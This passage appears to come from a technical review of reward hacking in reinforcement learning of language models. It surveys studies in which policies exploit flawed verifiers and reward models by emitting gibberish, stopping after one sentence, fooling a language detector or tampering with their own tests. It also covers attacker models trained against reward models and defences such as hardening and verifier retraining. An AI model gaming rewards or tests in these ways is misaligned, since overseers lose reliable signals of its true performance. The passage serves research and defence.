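| One in a million | 10% | 41% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 6% | 27% | 52% |

Rarity gives surprisingly little protection here. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer lowers the 10-nat maximum only from 76% to 52%.

How close the policy comes to the maximum depends on the rewards. If the exploit gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, the best policy under a drift penalty of weight β multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(1/β). An exploit that starts in one in a million answers ends up in about 2% of them when β is 0.1, and in about 76% when β is 0.067.

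The result is very different if the policy can already earn the reward with correct answers. Suppose half of its answers to every problem are correct and earn 1, as the exploit does. The best policy then raises the probability of correct answers and of the exploit by the same factor, so the exploit's probability never exceeds two in a million. Training should therefore increase exploits most on problems that the policy cannot solve.

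### Why the policy may never find it

The KL calculation describes what a policy could do if training led it straight to the exploit. But reinforcement learning can reward the exploit only after the policy has written it. Egashira and colleagues drew 256 answers per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. If each answer has a fixed one-in-a-million chance of containing the exploit, a run of that size has a 12% chance of producing it at least once, and a run with 3 million answers has a 95% chance. Training on other answers may raise or lower that one-in-a-million chance before the exploit first appears.

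A verifier that gives graded scores can lead the policy to an exploit it would almost never find by chance, because part of the exploit may earn partial credit. Suppose an exploit has two parts, each of which appears independently in one answer in a thousand. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the exploit earns no reward until both parts appear together, which takes about a million answers. If either part alone raises the score, the policy should produce one within about 500 answers, and training then makes that part common. The other part should appear alongside it after roughly a thousand more answers.

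### What policies learned from planted errors

To learn which errors a policy picks up, Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with many three-word phrases. They calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing the phrase were correct more or less often than other answers to the same question. They then trained a separate policy for each phrase they tested, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. The table gives four examples.

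| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompanied good reasoning spread even when they were fairly rare, because training on correct answers made them more common. Training then stalled because nearly every answer earned the reward. Whether a phrase that accompanied bad reasoning spread depended mostly on how common it was at the start. The policy never took up "let me verify", but with "reason step by" it learned to repeat the instructions instead of solving the problem.

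Every phrase in this experiment started in 5% to 15% of answers, so even a "rare" phrase appeared in about one answer in twenty. The results explain which common habits training amplifies, but provide little evidence about exploits that start in one answer in a million.

A policy's earlier training also affects which verifier errors it encounters. One model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the planted error did not harm it. But when the checker accepted answers close to the right number, the same model's accuracy fell at all but the strictest tolerance, while the other models mostly just stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model was already good at producing near misses, so the checker gave it little incentive to improve.

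Policies can also learn behaviour that seems unlikely at the start of training. When a checker rejected every answer in English, almost no answers earned a reward at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and another learned to fool the program that detected the language.

Gupta and Joshi report a wider range of delays from a study that planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely related to the task took longer to exploit. A developer who had stopped every run at step 60 would have concluded that all eight were harmless.

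Seeing a few examples of an exploit can be enough for a model to start using it later in training. In another study in the survey, researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which tampered with the tests. Two of the models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

### A verifier that failed after 450 iterations

Policies can find errors that nobody planted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports training runs in which a program checked each mathematical answer and a learned verifier rechecked the ones the program rejected. Fine-tuning had raised the learned verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

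The fine-tuned verifier seemed to work for about 450 iterations. Then the policy began answering with gibberish and single symbols. The training reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for a sample of 1,000 answers at each checkpoint fell steeply. Even the policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original, less accurate verifier.

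In separate tests, the original verifier accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols and 20.8% of gibberish, but the policy did not exploit it during training. The researchers suggest that their policies were too weak to find the exploits. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a policy trained from the same starting model did exploit the fine-tuned verifier. Gibberish was one of that policy's main exploits, even though the fine-tuned verifier had accepted less of it in the tests (10.6%). The outcome may have depended on luck or on which exact strings each verifier accepted. Either way, acceptance rates on a fixed list of attacks did not predict which run would fail.

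### Measuring the true score throughout training

Most studies can only estimate how good a policy's answers are. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes a task on which a program can compute this exactly. A software rule allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, explains the decision by naming the features responsible. The program can determine which features mattered by checking all 124,416 combinations of feature values. The true score is highest when an explanation names enough features to settle the decision and no irrelevant ones.

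The researchers trained policies for 150 steps against verifiers with deliberate flaws, while the exact verifier scored every answer without affecting training. The true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Flaw in the verifier | Features named, start to end | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 to 3.9; 4.0 to 3.8 | 0.838; 0.905 |
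| Checks only that the named features settle the decision | 6.0 to 7.5; 5.1 to 8.6 | 0.667; 0.639 |
| Rewards naming relevant features, with no penalty for others | 6.1 to 7.4 | 0.692 |
| Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 6.2 to 4.6 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 5.8 to 4.3; 3.9 to 4.5 | 0.678; 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated version of the rule | 5.0 to 3.3; 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.875; 0.840 |
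| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 5.3 to 4.2 | 0.865 |

Training with the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features led the policy to name nearly every feature. In the run that ended with a true score of 0.667, the flawed verifier gave a score of 0.940. The policy already named five or six features, so it only had to add a few more and did not need to discover any rare behavior. Almost any training run can produce an exploit that only requires the policy to do more of what it already does.

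The verifier that misread features at random did about as much damage, although it could not be exploited. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations. Closing every exploit is therefore not enough to make a verifier good for training. The verifier with the outdated rule did no measurable harm, because it still ranked most explanations in the right order.

When the researchers repeated the test of the verifier that checked only whether the features settled the decision, they found damage in all ten new runs, and in seven it was more than twice its standard error. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference. When they gave a weaker model more preliminary training, its starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764 and the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. This fits the argument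 that more capable policies exploit flaws more, though it is only one comparison.

### Training attackers against reward models

A deliberate attacker can find many exploits that ordinary training seldom reaches. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained attackers against reward models, which score responses to general requests instead of checking answers. Each attacker tried to write responses that the target model rated highly but another reward model rated badly. Its reward was

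R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the average for that request, and R₁ − C otherwise

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the other model's score, λ is a weight greater than 1, and C is a constant large enough to make failing the threshold always the worse result. The disagreement between the two models takes the place of a correct label, so the method misses any error that both models make.

To see what ordinary training would find, the researchers also trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table shows how often the target model preferred a response that the judge considered worse. The judge was a simulated "gold" reward model for the small target and people for the others.

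| Target reward model | Ordinary training, continued too long | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.6% | 100% |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 17.7% | 78.9% |

The results support part of the case for a weaker standard, because even excessive training produced far fewer failures than a deliberate attack. Some of the failures in the middle column may also be ordinary disagreements between the reward model and the judges. Replacing words with synonyms, a much cruder attack, succeeded at similar rates against the three large models.

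Bukharin and colleagues then hardened 8-billion-parameter reward models. In each round, they added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response labeled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the hardened model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

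These results weaken the case for training a verifier only on the policy's own answers. The attacker's responses were mostly unlike those of an ordinary policy, but training the verifier on them still made ordinary policy training more stable. Part of the benefit may not have required an attacker, because a rival method that used responses to other requests also did well. In the simulated setting, hardening improved the best policy only slightly and mainly delayed the decline. Adding more than about 1,000 attack responses made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety.

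### Gibberish that outscores good answers

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks much further from ordinary text, using responses that any reader would recognise as gibberish. Against a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark, 97.6% of the responses from one version of the attack and 100% from another scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same requests. Against a second reward model, the figures were 97.9% and 92.9%. Random gibberish almost never succeeded, so the attackers had found particular patterns that the models rewarded.

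These reward models are not robust in the worst case, but the experiment does not show what would happen in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues altered the attacker's output before scoring it, so the search could reach text that a language model would hardly ever write. They also used no drift penalty.

The KL bound suggests that such text could be very hard for a policy to reach. Suppose an exploit requires one particular string of 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in the experiment, and the starting policy gives each token a one-in-a-thousand chance. Writing the string every time would require a divergence of about 14,000 nats, and a policy limited to 10 nats could write it in fewer than one answer in a thousand. The divergence actually needed may be much lower, because many different strings worked and their repetitiveness makes later tokens easier to predict. For one version of the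 attack, responses shortened to 1,792 tokens scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers, so a policy could not have used a short piece of the gibberish instead.

### An attack that missed the policy's exploit

A verifier that resists a powerful attack may still be exploited by the policy trained against it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They used the models' gradients to search for tokens that would raise a flawed solution's score when added to it. With 100 added tokens, the score from a small Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same attack failed against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

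They then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against the Qwen model on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The reward reached its maximum within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after writing a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

The gradient attack had full access to the model's weights, but it could not have found this simple exploit because it only added tokens to solutions that already contained mistakes. A solution's overall score was the lowest score of any step, so those mistakes kept it low. The policy, however, could leave out the mathematics altogether, so its solutions contained nothing for the model to mark wrong.

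The policy trained against the Skywork model reached a reward above 0.8, though its accuracy never exceeded about 4%. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from style. In both runs, the problems were so hard that the policy could earn very little reward by solving them. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that policies able to tamper with their own tests learned to do so most readily when rewards for genuine solutions were scarce.

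### Retraining the verifier during the run

Developers can also retrain the verifier on the policy's own answers as training proceeds, provided that the correct labels come from a source other than the verifier. They then don't have to defend against exploits that the policy never uses. Retraining also keeps the verifier's training data current, which matters because a verifier can become less accurate as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. In another study, a weak judge graded answers against a medical marking scheme, and the undeserved share of the credit it newly awarded rose from 39% to 65% during training, while a strong judge showed no such trend.

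The survey also compares two versions of a reward based on a model's confidence in its own answers. A policy exploited the frozen version at about step 100, while the version that changed with the policy lasted through a 150-step run. Longer runs elsewhere collapsed even with the changing version, so updating a verifier may only postpone failure.

Retraining lags behind the policy, because developers train the verifier against an exploit only after the policy has earned rewards for it. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of answers, and developers label 200 random answers every 100 steps. Each sample has an 18% chance of including the exploit. In those 100 steps, a run with 256 answers per step trains on 25,600 answers, about 26 of which use the exploit and earn a reward. Labelling the answers whose scores have risen most would improve the odds of finding the exploit, but the policy would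 still have been rewarded for it first.

Correcting the verifier may also come too late to fix the policy. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each answer with others to the same question. If nearly every answer now uses the exploit, the corrected verifier rejects them all, so they get the same score and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. Developers then have to return to an earlier copy of the policy.

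Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed checker and an exact one to test how often training needs correct rewards. Using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stalled, but the run with the trigger "python" needed it on every other step. Even then, the policy usually kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Developers can reduce the need for such repairs by giving the learned part of a verifier less to judge. The verifier in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone, checks every state-changing action against a reference solution. A program checks exact details such as identifiers, and a language model judges only flexible text such as messages, with added checks against reward hacking. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the verifier's precision was 0.99, compared with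 0.53 for a language model judging alone. But about 1% of the attempts it accepted were wrong, and if a policy could repeat whatever got them accepted, training would make that behaviour more common.

### How hard to attack before training

A developer who relies on a verifier's on-policy robustness has to consider every policy the run might produce, including the last. The developer can test for this by training sneaky provers from the same starting policy before the real run begins.

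The strength of evidence from such a test depends on how much the provers search. The run of 128,000 answers had a 12% chance of producing a one-in-a-million exploit. Ten sneaky provers, each with the same budget, would together have a 72% chance, again assuming the exploit's probability stayed constant. If they found nothing, the developer would have some reason to trust the verifier for a run of that size. The evidence would be much weaker for a run ten times as long, or for a stronger policy that writes the exploit more often.
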